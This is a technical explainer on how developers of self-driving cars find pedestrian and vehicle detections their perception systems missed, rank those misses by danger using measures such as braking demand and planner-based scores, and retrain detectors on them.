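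A hard-braking trigger doesn't work if the car never detects the pedestrian, because the car then has no reason to brake. Carrier Management reported in May 2026 that workers in Utah review video from Teslas using FSD, including clips of cars hitting cats, dogs or deer. According to the report, which draws on interviews with nine former labellers and a former engineer, the cars sometimes don't brake before impact. Hard braking alone would not have triggered the saving of those clips, so Tesla evidently has some other way of collecting them. An impact sensor might work, but not if the car narrowly missed the animal.

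Robotaxis can also save data when they request help from a remote employee. A request means the software could not determine how to proceed, perhaps because an object's class kept changing or a detected obstacle was blocking the lane. These recordings are likely to contain uncertain detections and false alarms, but they are less likely to contain complete misses, because an undetected pedestrian would not trigger a request.

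Waymo (2026) describes an AI "critic" that detects undesirable driving both in simulation and on the road. In its 2025 post, Waymo explains that large "teacher" models produce training signals for smaller "student" models, which then search driving logs for problematic scenarios. Such a critic can flag a car for passing too close to someone even if the car did not brake hard. But if its inputs include only the objects the car detected, it will rate driving smoothly past a missed pedestrian as good driving.

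### Comparing a silent model with the human driver

Shadow mode runs software without letting it control the car, to find where it disagrees with the human driver. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla says it runs features in the background of customers' cars so it can compare them with its existing driver assistance and with how people drive.

Suppose a driver brakes for a pedestrian 30 metres ahead while the silent model plans to continue at 12 metres per second. The difference triggers a recording, which an engineer can use to check whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected her but predicted that she would stop at the kerb.

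Other triggers can run on the same cars. Tesla developed more than 200 over four months, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021), which reports on a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work. These triggers included disagreement between cameras or between cameras and radar, and scenes such as tunnel entrances that might need special care. The newsletter Dynamically Typed puts the number at 221 and describes a cycle in which Tesla ran models silently, observed their predictions and adjusted the triggers to collect new training data. Human annotators, radar and networks too slow to run in the car then labelled the images.

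These accounts are from 2021, so they don't show which triggers Tesla uses now. A car without radar can't make the comparison with radar. It can still compare its cameras with one another, but darkness or glare may affect all of them.

When a driving network disagrees with a human driver, it has not necessarily made an error. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict steering and speed from camera video recorded in Switzerland. They counted a failure whenever the predicted steering angle or speed differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount. Many of the failures were at intersections, partly because the network didn't know where the driver was going. If the driver turned right and the network predicted going straight, this counted as a failure even though both choices were safe.

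Giving the silent model the planned route would remove many of these cases, but people also differ in how fast they drive and how early they brake, so the threshold for disagreement matters. Hecker and colleagues used limits from 5 degrees of steering and 2 km/h to 10 degrees and 5 km/h. They trained another network to predict failures up to two seconds ahead, so that a human could take over in time. When a human drove the 25% of the time that this network rated most hazardous, the safety gain over having the human and the car alternate at regular intervals was 19% with the strictest limits and 154% with the loosest. They suggest that under strict limits, small variations in the recorded driving may obscure the real failures. They also measured safety by agreement with a human driver, so these gains are not reductions in crashes.

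Shadow mode doesn't flag a miss when the human and the model would drive the same way. If a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement, the driver continues at the same speed, and so does a model that never detected her. The same problem occurs when the driver also misses someone. On a dark road, the driver and the model may both fail to react to a person in black clothes, so the car saves nothing.

Because the human is driving, the silent model is also never tested in the situations its own decisions would create. If the model would have approached a line of parked cars too fast, it is still tested only at the speed the human chose. At that speed a pedestrian may be easy to detect in time, but at the model's speed the same detection might have come too late.

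Each trigger finds only certain kinds of misses, so a developer should also save short recordings at random. If reviewers find misses in 15% of the random recordings and 27% of those saved by a trigger, the trigger is helping. The random recordings also include people the detector missed when nobody braked, took over or disagreed with the software, but reviewers must look through a lot of ordinary driving to find them.

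## Ranking misses by the danger they pose

Searching driving logs can produce far more misses than people have time to review. In the study by Kaul and colleagues, three research systems each missed between 3,252 and 3,865 cars in the roughly 50 minutes of driving in nuScenes' validation set. The study counted missed cars by track rather than by frame.

Most misses are probably harmless. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) continued 1,200 simulated drives in which the Apollo driving system had shown perception weaknesses. Only 11 ended in a collision, an unnecessary stop or the wrong destination. A team that reviews misses in the order they were recorded could spend weeks on missed parked cars before it reaches a missed pedestrian in the lane.

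Engineers rank misses by danger, which they can estimate from how soon a collision would happen, how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it, or how much the miss changes the car's plan.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary pedestrian 30 metres ahead has a TTC of two seconds. Kaul and colleagues treat a TTC below two seconds as critical.

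Time to collision (TTC) is easy to calculate, but the same TTC can be much more dangerous at a higher speed. Two seconds is plenty of time to stop from 5 m/s but very little from 25 m/s.

### Braking and steering effort

Braking demand takes this into account. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v and the detector first finds a stationary object at distance R. During the reaction time t, the car covers a distance of v·t. Under a steady deceleration a, it then needs a further v²/(2a) to stop. To stop just short of the object, these two distances must add up to R:

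v·t + v²/(2a) = R,

which gives

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)).

The table uses a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

| Speed | Distance at first detection | TTC | Braking demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 2.0 s | 4.4 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 1.3 s | 7.3 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 12 m | 0.8 s | 15 m/s² |
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 2.0 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m/s | 50 m | 2.0 s | 7.4 m/s² |

Kaul and colleagues assume that a car can brake at no more than 10 m/s². A car travelling at 15 m/s must brake that hard to avoid an object 15.75 metres away, so if the detector first finds the object at 12 metres, braking alone cannot prevent a collision.

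If the object is moving away at a constant speed, the closing speed replaces v in the formula. A car travelling at 15 m/s needs to brake at only 1.2 m/s² for a vehicle 12 metres ahead moving at 10 m/s, compared with 15 m/s² if that vehicle were stationary.

Kaul and colleagues calculate the demand for every frame in which the detector missed the object. They call the highest value, capped at 10 m/s², the Maximum Deceleration Rate. It doesn't reflect how long the miss lasted. For the vehicle in the earlier 16-second example, the demand peaked at only 2.4 m/s².

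Braking demand can also rank slow approaches too low. At 2 m/s, the demand stays below 4 m/s² until the object is 1.1 metres away. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) found a similar problem in simulation. Its monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a vehicle ahead, but these were slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. Two common braking measures stayed below their trigger thresholds until contact. A slow collision that might only dent another car's bumper could kill a child sitting on the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes the potential damage from a collision in its score, along with the object's speed, orientation, distance and size.

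A car may also be able to steer around the object. To move sideways by a distance y in time T, it needs a lateral acceleration of 2y/T². For two cars 1.8 metres wide to pass with a margin of 0.5 metres, their centres must be 2.3 metres apart. If the missed car is directly ahead and the collision is two seconds away, 1.7 seconds remain after the reaction time, and the car needs 1.6 m/s². If the collision is one second away, it needs 9.4 m/s², well above the 5 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues allow.

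A miss can look much less serious when steering is considered as well as braking. For the vehicle that one nuScenes system missed for 38 frames, braking demand reached the 10 m/s² limit, but steering demand was only about 0.5 m/s². Kaul and colleagues conclude that a gentle lane change would have been enough. That is true only if the next lane is free, which their formula doesn't check.

### How much braking the missed vehicles required

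Kaul and colleagues applied these measures to missed cars and trucks in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset. Two of their three systems used only LiDAR, and the third combined LiDAR with cameras. The researchers used the 2-metre matching rule and sorted the missed tracks into four zones.

| Zone | TTC | Braking demand | Steering demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Over 3 s | Under 2 m/s² | Under 1 m/s² |
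| Moderate | 2–3 s | 2–4 m/s² | 1–2 m/s² |
| Critical | 1–2 s | 4–6 m/s² | 2–4 m/s² |
| Imminent | Under 1 s | Over 6 m/s² | Over 4 m/s² |

They report that 70% to 84% of the missed tracks on nuScenes were in the safe zone when classified by braking demand. The top of that range doesn't fit their own counts. Depending on the system and the type of vehicle, 21% to 32% of missed tracks required braking of at least 4 m/s², which leaves at most 79% for the safe and moderate zones together. On Argoverse 2, 19% to 30% required braking that hard. In either dataset, a reviewer could leave most of the misses until last.

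Braking demand also selected different misses than TTC did. By this measure, 3,237 missed tracks on nuScenes across the three systems would have required firm braking, above 3 m/s². Of these, 42% never came under the two-second TTC limit, and 32% had a TTC above four seconds. A review queue based on the two-second limit would have left out more than 1,300 of these tracks.

Speed can explain some of these cases, as the 25 m/s row in the earlier table shows. Others may involve a braking vehicle. If two vehicles are travelling at the same speed, TTC is infinite until the one ahead starts to slow, whereas Kaul and colleagues include its deceleration in their calculation.

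However, the published equations seem to overstate the braking demand in such cases. Suppose the car and a missed vehicle 80 metres ahead are both travelling at 15 m/s, and the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s². It stops after 28 metres, so the car has about 104 metres left after its reaction time and needs to brake at only 1.1 m/s². Taken literally, the equations let the vehicle keep decelerating after it has stopped, as though it were reversing towards the car, and give a demand just above 4 m/s². This would put a distant vehicle in the critical zone merely because it braked. An engineer using the measure should prevent the missed vehicle's speed from falling below zero.

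### Missed vehicles outside the car's path

More seriously, Kaul and colleagues warn that many of the missed car tracks they rated critical or worse received a high braking demand even though the self-driving car had no reason to brake. On nuScenes, about 90% of these tracks were off the self-driving car's path, meaning that they never came within 1.75 metres of it sideways. Their median sideways distance was more than 20 metres.

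The cause is the filter that decides which objects could collide with the car. It draws an ellipse around all the positions each vehicle could plausibly reach, and lets a missed object through if its ellipse overlaps the car's within five seconds. It allows sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², so after five seconds each ellipse extends 25 metres to either side, and two cars driving side by side 50 metres apart would pass the filter. It has no information about lanes, kerbs or barriers, so it lets through oncoming traffic on the other side of the road.

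This also weakens the comparison with TTC. Kaul and colleagues don't report how many of the 42% were in the car's path. If most of them were on another road, TTC correctly excluded them.

They also tested a stricter filter, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two boxes touch. The table combines the cars and trucks that the three systems missed on nuScenes, 12,656 tracks in all.

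| Filter | Missed tracks kept | Of these, needing at least 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Every position within reach | 12,446 (98%) | 2,946 |
| One predicted path | 303 (2%) | 47 |

At two minutes per track, the looser filter's queue would take about 98 hours to review and the tighter filter's about an hour and a half. But the shorter queue probably leaves out some dangerous misses. The three systems had 2,379 missed car tracks rated critical or worse. If 10% were in the self-driving car's path, that would be about 240, of which the tighter filter kept at most 47. The tighter filter assumes that both vehicles will keep moving as they are, so it can discard a vehicle that is about to cut in or brake.

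A sensible queue would start with those 47 tracks, continue with the other critical tracks in the car's path, and end with a random sample of the rest to check for dangerous misses that were ranked too low. Kaul and colleagues suggest a map-based filter, which could remove traffic behind a barrier but keep a vehicle waiting to pull out of a side road. They say their scores are suitable for screening and finding failures, but not for certifying that a car is safe.

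Their study used human labels, but a queue built from ordinary logs has to use the position and speed estimated by whatever method suggested the miss. False candidates can then rise to the top, because a nonexistent pedestrian 5 metres ahead of a moving car produces a very high braking demand. Engineers can remove some of these automatically, such as a stationary pedestrian whose supposed position the car later drove straight through.

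### Change in the planner's decision

Braking formulas don't account for the car's planned maneuver. A missed cyclist in the right-hand lane matters much more if the car is about to turn right. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) therefore measures how much an error changes a planner's output.

They trained a neural network on 1.2 million vehicle trajectories from nuScenes. It receives a map and the boxes from the last two seconds. For each quarter-second of the next four seconds, it predicts how likely the car is to be in each cell of a grid, with cells 0.3 metres wide. The network runs once with the true boxes and once with the detector's boxes, and the score is the difference between the two predictions. They call it planning KL-divergence (PKL):

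PKL = Σ over future times of Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the probability of a cell given the true boxes, q is its probability given the detector's boxes, and the inner sum covers all cells.

Suppose there are only two cells at one future time, "stopped" and "driven on". With a pedestrian's box present, the planner gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the box, it gives 0.2 and 0.8. The score is

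0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15.

If removing a parked car's box changes the probabilities only to 0.88 and 0.12, the score is 0.002. The pedestrian would go near the front of the queue and the parked car near the back.

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains that PKL is normally an average over a whole dataset, which is useful for comparing detectors. To rank individual objects, Philion and colleagues removed one true box at a time and recalculated the score. The objects that mattered most were not always the closest. In a separate test, removing fast or nearby vehicles raised PKL more than removing slow or distant ones, while the standard nuScenes score hardly changed.

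Philion and colleagues also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and with the nuScenes score 21%. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers chose scenes where the two scores ranked the errors differently, every frame contained a false alarm as well as possible misses, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. Agreement with untrained viewers also doesn't show that PKL predicts collisions.

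A change of plan is not always dangerous. If a missed van shifts the planned path from the left side of a wide lane to the middle, PKL rises even if both paths are safe. The planner also has no destination. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) points out that its prediction at an intersection may therefore be ambiguous between turning left and turning right, even when no box is missing. It also found that one detector's PKL averaged 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although its average precision was almost the same. A missed pedestrian directly in front of a waiting car could therefore rank too low by PKL.

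Developers can reduce some of these problems by using their own planner and the car's actual route, but they should be careful about which objects they leave out. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and scores only objects that affect planning, but it first removes occluded objects, which could include a child stepping out between parked cars.

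### Comparing the risk with and without the missed object

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) estimates danger more directly. The method takes two scenes, the one the car perceived and a plausible alternative that includes the missed object. It keeps the car's plan the same in both, predicts 1,000 possible futures for each scene, and gives each future a risk score based on, for example, time to collision.

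The method then sets a limit that most futures in the perceived scene stay below. The relative scenario risk is the probability that the cost in the alternative scene exceeds this limit when the cost in the perceived scene does not:

risk = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ),

where A is the cost in the perceived scene, B is the cost in the alternative and θ is the limit.

Suppose 90% of futures stay below the limit when the crossing appears empty, but only 5% do when a pedestrian is added. Ignoring sampling error, the risk is at least 1 − 0.05/0.9, or 94%. This exceeds the researchers' 90% threshold, so the miss triggers an alarm. If the pedestrian is instead walking away on the far pavement and 88% of futures stay below the limit, the lower bound on the risk is only 2%, so there is no alarm.

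Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios built from NuPlan, a public driving dataset. Of these, 15 had a missing obstacle in the car's path, 20 had one outside it, and the rest had other perception errors. The best version of the method had twice the F1 score of the best alternative, and its first alarm came on average 4.72 seconds before a collision. An alternative that assumed the car and everyone around it would steer towards a collision caught about as many dangerous scenarios as the best version but had the lowest precision, much like the loose filter of Kaul and colleagues.

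The test was easier than the task would be on the road. The researchers created each alternative scene by adding a little noise to the true positions and speeds, so the method effectively started with the objects the car had missed. A car would have to get this information from another sensor or an earlier frame, and if that source had missed the object too, the car would have no alternative scene to compare. This is less of a problem in a review queue, because each candidate miss already comes with an object to put back into the scene.

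### How long a vehicle ahead can vanish

Simulations can remove a vehicle from the car's perception for a set time to test how long a gap in detection has to be before it causes a crash. The scores above don't measure this directly.

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) hid the vehicle ahead from a simulated car's perception as the car followed it on a highway. When the vehicle disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. With normal perception, the car never hit it in the same scenario. The gap delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds.

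The 0.4-second figure depends on how the simulated car was programmed, so it is not a general safety limit. The car's emergency brake engaged only when the time to collision fell to 1.2 seconds, so a 0.6-second delay used up half the remaining time and doubled the braking required. When a missed vehicle reappeared, the controller also treated it as a new object and lost the earlier estimate of the hazard. Slowing down whenever perception became unstable reduced the collision rate to 9.4% but made journeys 6.8% longer. Ganiuly and colleagues don't report the speeds or distinguish half-second gaps from much longer ones.

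Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the gaps more systematically in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They connected Apollo's planning software to a simulator and had the software follow a vehicle averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The vehicle randomly disappeared from the list of detected objects and returned, with gaps averaging up to ten seconds. They ran each setting at least 30 times.

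The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then levelled off. The longest gap between detections mattered much more than the rate. A detector that finds a vehicle 75% of the time might lose it for a tenth of a second in every 0.4 seconds, or for five seconds in every 20. If the car is closing at 5 m/s, it covers half a metre during the short gap and 25 metres during the long one. Even with a low detection rate, Apollo could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

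The simulations also suggest that the danger depends on which vehicle the detector misses. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights, where five other vehicles had right of way. Missed detections multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2. Errors involving the first vehicle multiplied the odds by 6.1, while errors involving the third multiplied them by 0.24. Those two figures also include runs with phantom vehicles, and the car used a simple controller that looked for gaps in traffic. The apparent benefit of an error on the third vehicle probably comes from the timing of this scenario.

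Short gaps can be more dangerous when a pedestrian is crossing. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a jaywalker whom Apollo detected in every frame but sometimes treated as a new object. As the chance of losing track of her approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, so it failed to predict that she would enter its path and didn't brake, much as in the Tempe crash. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Apollo detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time during the four seconds before a collision, and didn't detect the pedestrian reliably until the last half-second.

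Engineers could therefore use the longest gap to rank missed vehicles that tie at the maximum braking score. When the missed object is a person crossing the road, engineers should also rank the miss higher if the track broke or restarted, even if each gap lasted only one frame.

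## Retraining the detector on its misses

After ranking the misses, engineers can use the worst of them as training examples. Training adjusts the detector's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to bring that output closer to the labels. If the training data contained few people in dark clothes at night, adding several thousand more examples may teach the detector to find them.

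Retraining can also make a detector worse. New examples can cause errors in scenes it used to get right, and a frame with incomplete labels can teach it to ignore a real pedestrian.

### From one miss to a new training set

A reviewer first confirms the miss by checking that the pedestrian is visible in the raw sensor data. If a van hid her completely, a label at her position would teach the detector to report pedestrians where the sensors show only a van.

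An annotator then labels her in every frame that shows her, including those where the detector found her. This takes less work than labelling frame by frame because annotation tools work on whole tracks, as Jiang, Najibi and colleagues point out in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022).

One image of a missed pedestrian has little effect on a network that learns from hundreds of thousands of images, so the engineer searches the logs for similar cases. These need to be varied, because two hundred consecutive frames of one man at a bus stop improve the detector little more than a handful would. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020), a study from NVIDIA, compared ways of choosing 10,000 images to label. A random choice gave a detector with an average precision of 69.7 out of 100. Choosing the images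 on which the models were least certain gave 70.4, and the best of the methods that also favoured variety gave 71.3.

The engineer also has to decide what share of the training data the new cases should make up. If 500 new frames join 850,000 old ones and training draws frames at random, about one frame in 1,700 is new. Using each new frame 20 times raises the share to 1.2%. Repeating them much more often risks overfitting, where the network memorises those 500 frames instead of learning what they have in common.

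Engineers can retrain the detector from scratch or fine-tune it, which means they continue training the existing network, usually with smaller weight updates. Either way, the training set should still include the old data. The new detector will have different misses, so engineers run it on the logs again and repeat the cycle. They have to keep some confirmed misses out of training to test the new detector on them.

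### How a missing label teaches the detector to ignore someone

For each place in an image, a typical detector estimates the probability p that a pedestrian is there. Standard training measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p at a labelled pedestrian and −ln(1 − p) everywhere else. To reduce the total loss, training raises p at the labels and lowers it everywhere else, including at any unlabelled pedestrian.

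Suppose a detector misses a woman at a bus stop, so an engineer adds the frame to the training set and labels her but not the two people waiting beside her.

| Person | Score p | Label | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman the engineer recovered | 0.15 | Pedestrian | 1.90 | Raises her score |
| Man the detector had found | 0.90 | None | 2.30 | Lowers his score |
| Boy the detector had also missed | 0.05 | None | 0.05 | Lowers his score slightly |

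The man adds more to the loss than the woman does, so training on this frame pushes the detector slightly harder to stop detecting him than to start detecting her. That first push is strong because the detector was good at recognising him. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) calls this false-negative supervision, since the labels now contain misses.

The focal loss, a common technique for learning from difficult examples, makes the problem worse. It multiplies each term by the size of the error raised to a power, often 2, so easy background counts for little. In the example, it multiplies the man's loss by 0.90² and the woman's by 0.85². His loss goes from 1.2 to about 1.4 times hers because detecting him counts as a bad false alarm.

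The damage from missing labels also depends on the detector's design. A one-stage detector predicts boxes directly and usually treats every location that overlaps no label as background. A two-stage detector first proposes regions and trains on only a sample of the background ones, so it skips many unlabelled objects by chance. *S²Teacher* (2025) gives this as the reason two-stage detectors cope better. Its tests used aerial images with only 5% of the objects labelled, far fewer than in a driving log with a few gaps.

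Liang, Su and colleagues (2024) show in *AIDE* how severe the effect can be in driving images. Their system finds images of a class that the detector doesn't yet know, labels the new objects automatically and retrains the detector. After retraining, the detector's AP on the classes it already knew was 1.58% without automatic labels for those classes and 26.6% with them. The new images presumably contained many cars and people, and without labels they counted as background.

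### Four ways to deal with missing labels

Engineers can handle the unlabelled man at the bus stop in four ways.

| Remedy | What it does about the man | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full labelling | An annotator labels everyone in the frame | Cost |
| Ignore region | Training skips the area around him | Someone has to know he is there |
| Soft weight | His area counts for less in the loss | It protects false alarms too |
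| Offline label | A large offline model labels him | Its errors become training data |

Full labelling is the safest choice for a small number of frames. The nuScenes frames in the camera and LiDAR comparison contained about 31 labelled objects each, so fully labelling 500 similar frames would mean drawing over 15,000 boxes to label perhaps 500 missed pedestrians.

Ignore regions suit crowds and unclear figures that an annotator can see but can't label reliably. Ignoring everything in the frame except the recovered woman leaves no examples of background, so the detector may start to report people in the bus shelter's reflections. SparseDet takes a less drastic approach, dividing the image into labelled, unlabelled and background regions. *MonoSAOD* (2026) explains that SparseDet trains the detector to give consistent output in the unlabelled regions instead of treating them as empty.

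Soft weights need no extra annotation. *SPWOOD* (2026), which concerns rotated boxes rather than driving, treats an unlabelled object as a probable missing label if the detector's confidence in it passes a threshold, and changes how much the object adds to the loss. With a weight of 0.2, for example, the man's loss would fall from 2.30 to 0.46. The loss for a signpost that the detector confidently mistakes for a person would fall in the same way, so the detector would be slower to correct that mistake. The boy's loss would not fall, because his score of 0.05 makes him look like ordinary background, so soft weights help much less with people the detector misses than with people it already recognises.

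Another model can label the boy automatically if it detects him. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* describes Co-mining, which trains two detectors together, each on the other's confident predictions. If both miss the same person, neither supplies a label, so joint misses are a problem in training as well as in searching. An offline model that uses later frames is more likely to detect the boy.

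Automatic labels also need to be in the right place. *MonoSAOD* argues that classification confidence is an unreliable way to choose labels for 3D detection from a single camera, because it doesn't measure whether the box's position, size and direction are accurate. A model can assign 95% confidence to a car and still place it five metres too far away. Training on that label would teach the detector to overestimate distance, which would make the self-driving car react late.

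A developer can combine these methods. People label the missed pedestrian and everyone near the car's path, an offline model labels the rest, and training ignores places where the models disagree and nobody has checked.

### Retraining on brief misses

In *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018), Jin, RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested whether a pedestrian detector improves when it learns from its own brief misses. They ran Faster R-CNN on 40 videos of driving and walking, each about half an hour long. Where the detector found a person in the frames before and after a gap, they automatically filled in the missing box and added the frame to the training data as a "hard positive".

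They also collected hard negatives, which are detections that appear in one frame and have no match in the frames around it. They treated these as background in training because most are false alarms. In samples checked by hand, about 83% of 300 filled-in frames were correct, and 244 of 328 isolated detections were clearly false alarms.

The detector had already learned from 128,419 labelled images in the Caltech pedestrian dataset. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned it on these images and the new frames. The table gives its log-average miss rate, which is the miss rate averaged over a range of false-alarm rates, on Caltech's test images.

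| Training | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original detector | 23.8% |
| Longer training on the original images | 22.4% |
| With hard positives | 19.4% |
| With hard negatives | 18.8% |
| With both | 18.7% |

The second row shows that longer training alone accounts for about a third of the gain from hard positives. In another comparison, Jin and colleagues used the frames with hard negatives but labelled every confident detection, including the isolated ones, as a real person. The miss rate improved only slightly, so most of the benefit came from correcting the labels rather than from adding more video.

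Removing false alarms lowered this miss rate as much as adding missed people did. This can happen because the measure compares detectors at the same false-alarm rates, so a detector with fewer false alarms can use a lower score threshold and find more people.

A stronger detector, SDS-RCNN, instead did best with hard positives alone (8.7%, against 9.1% with hard negatives added). Hard negatives reduced its false alarms but also its recall. Wrong labels may be part of the reason. In the check on Faster R-CNN, nearly a fifth of the isolated detections were apparently real pedestrians, whom the method would train the detector to ignore.

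These results are evidence that a detector can learn from its brief misses without human labels. They don't show that it learned to find people it had missed throughout a video. Those people had no automatic labels, so any who appeared in the new frames counted as background.

### Choosing images by disagreement

Active learning takes another approach. It uses the models' own output to choose which unlabelled images people should label. Haussmann and colleagues trained several detectors separately and looked for places where they disagreed, using a measure called mutual information:

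MI = H(average p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is largest when p is 0.5, so it measures uncertainty. If two detectors give a place scores of 0.9 and 0.1, MI is 0.37. If both give 0.5, MI is zero because the scores match, even though both detectors are uncertain. MI is also zero if both give 0.02, so a pedestrian whom every detector misses adds nothing to an image's priority.

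The researchers tested the method on people and bicycles at night. They started with a detector trained on about 850,000 images, few of which showed people or bicycles at night. An ensemble of eight detectors chose 19,000 images for labelling from two million unlabelled night images, and human experts chose another 19,000. The researchers trained on 90% of each set, kept 10% for testing, and repeated this with three different splits. The table gives the gain in AP points over the starting detector.

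| Objects | All night test images: experts | All night test images: ensemble | Experts' test images: experts | Experts' test images: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Bicycles | 1.4 | 5.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Cars | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Retraining on either selection of images helped, and the results suggest that the ensemble chose at least as well as the experts, without the manual search. The ensemble's selection gave far better results on the full set of night test images, but the ensemble had also chosen half of those, so they resembled its training images. On the test images the experts had chosen, its advantage in detecting people almost disappeared. That comparison may favour the experts, because they often picked many frames from one video, and similar frames may have ended up in both training and testing.

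### The share of difficult cases

Another NVIDIA experiment tested the effect of showing the detector difficult images more than once. Haussmann and colleagues started with 100,000 random images and added 200,000 in each of three rounds. In one version, the ensemble could select images already in the training set, adding another copy of each. The table gives the results after the third round.

| Choice of training images | Different images | AP, people | AP, cars | AP, all classes |
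|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 700,000 | 69.5 | 92.3 | 69.2 |
| Ensemble, new images only | 700,000 | 69.1 | 91.8 | 69.5 |
| Ensemble, new and old images | 402,000 | 74.7 | 91.9 | 73.2 |
| Every image available | 850,000 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 69.0 |

The detector trained on 402,000 images, many of them repeated, did much better on people than the one trained on all 850,000. After the first round, selecting only new images also beat random selection on people, 72.5 to 68.1. By the third round, the ensemble had selected most of the collection, including the easy images, and the advantage was gone.

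An engineer who adds recovered misses to a growing dataset may see little improvement, because they become a tiny share of it. In the 2020 experiments, raising that share lowered the score for cars by only about 0.4 points. The best share for a current detector may be quite different, but a developer can find it by training with several shares and comparing the results on held-out recordings.

### Rare objects and hard objects

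A correctly labelled miss can still be a poor training example. Jiang and colleagues at Waymo distinguish between rare objects and hard ones. A detector may miss a flatbed trailer 20 metres away because its training data contained few of them, and more examples should help. More examples help much less when it misses a car 70 metres away because only a few laser points reached the car, since the sensor recorded too little information.

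The researchers tested this with vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset, keeping the labels for 10% of the recordings and hiding the rest. When a strong offline model labelled the other 90%, the retrained detector was about as good on common vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels. On vehicles longer than 7 metres, its AP was only 43.6, compared with 60.2 for the detector trained on human labels. The automatic labels were apparently weakest for these long vehicles, which the detector most needed help with.

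They then revealed the human labels for 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those hidden, and kept the offline labels for everything else. To choose the tracks, they estimated how common each detected object was from the detector's internal features x, using

rareness = −ln p(x),

where p(x) is high if the training data contain many similar objects. They also removed objects that were probably hard, meaning those with 200 or fewer laser points or at least 50 metres away. This raised AP for large vehicles by 31% in relative terms, to about 57. With 6% of the tracks, the detector matched the one trained entirely on human labels, for both common and large vehicles.

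Large vehicles made up 2.6% of randomly chosen tracks and 13.7% of the tracks on which five detectors disagreed most. When the researchers removed hard objects from the second group, the share of large vehicles rose to 24.6%.

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues tested a method that used the hidden labels to pick tracks on which the detector had failed or had low confidence. They report that this favoured difficult objects and didn't help. A list of confirmed misses may therefore be a worse training set than a list of unusual objects.

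*IDEAL-M3D* (2025), which studies 3D detection from a single camera, found that methods that chose objects to label based on uncertainty favoured distant ones, and their results on the KITTI dataset fell sharply. A method that chose varied objects did better with 60% of KITTI's labels than training on all of them. On Waymo's data, which contain many similar video frames, it reached 95% to 97% of the fully labelled result with a quarter of the labels. The main results are for vehicles, but they support the older finding that variety matters more than difficulty.

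Developers shouldn't apply the filter for hard objects too mechanically. A pedestrian returns far fewer laser points than a truck, so a minimum of 200 points would remove many pedestrians who are clear in the camera image. It would also remove a child half hidden between parked cars. That miss should stay on the list of dangerous misses even if more examples don't help the detector find such a child.

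Like the tracker-based search, this method can't help with an object the detector never finds. But if the detector finds a trailer in even one frame, an annotator can label the whole track, including the frames where the detector missed it.

### Synthetic and edited scenes

Some cases, such as a child running into the road at night, are too dangerous to stage and too rare to collect. Engineers can create them by editing real recordings or generating new ones. The software has the position of each object it places, so it can label them all automatically.

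*Object-Scene-Camera Decomposition and Recomposition for Data-Efficient Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a method that separates driving images into objects and empty scenes, then combines them in new ways. One version needs only about 5% of the usual labels, because people label each object once per clip, in the frame where it is closest. The method should largely avoid the partial-label problem because it removes the original objects from a scene before adding new ones. However, any pedestrian it fails to remove becomes an unlabelled part of the "empty" scene.

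Editing images is most likely to help when the real data contain the relevant objects but rarely in the arrangement the detector needs to learn. For example, a team may have thousands of clear images of children on pavements but few of children between parked cars. Editing can combine a real child and real parked cars in that new arrangement.

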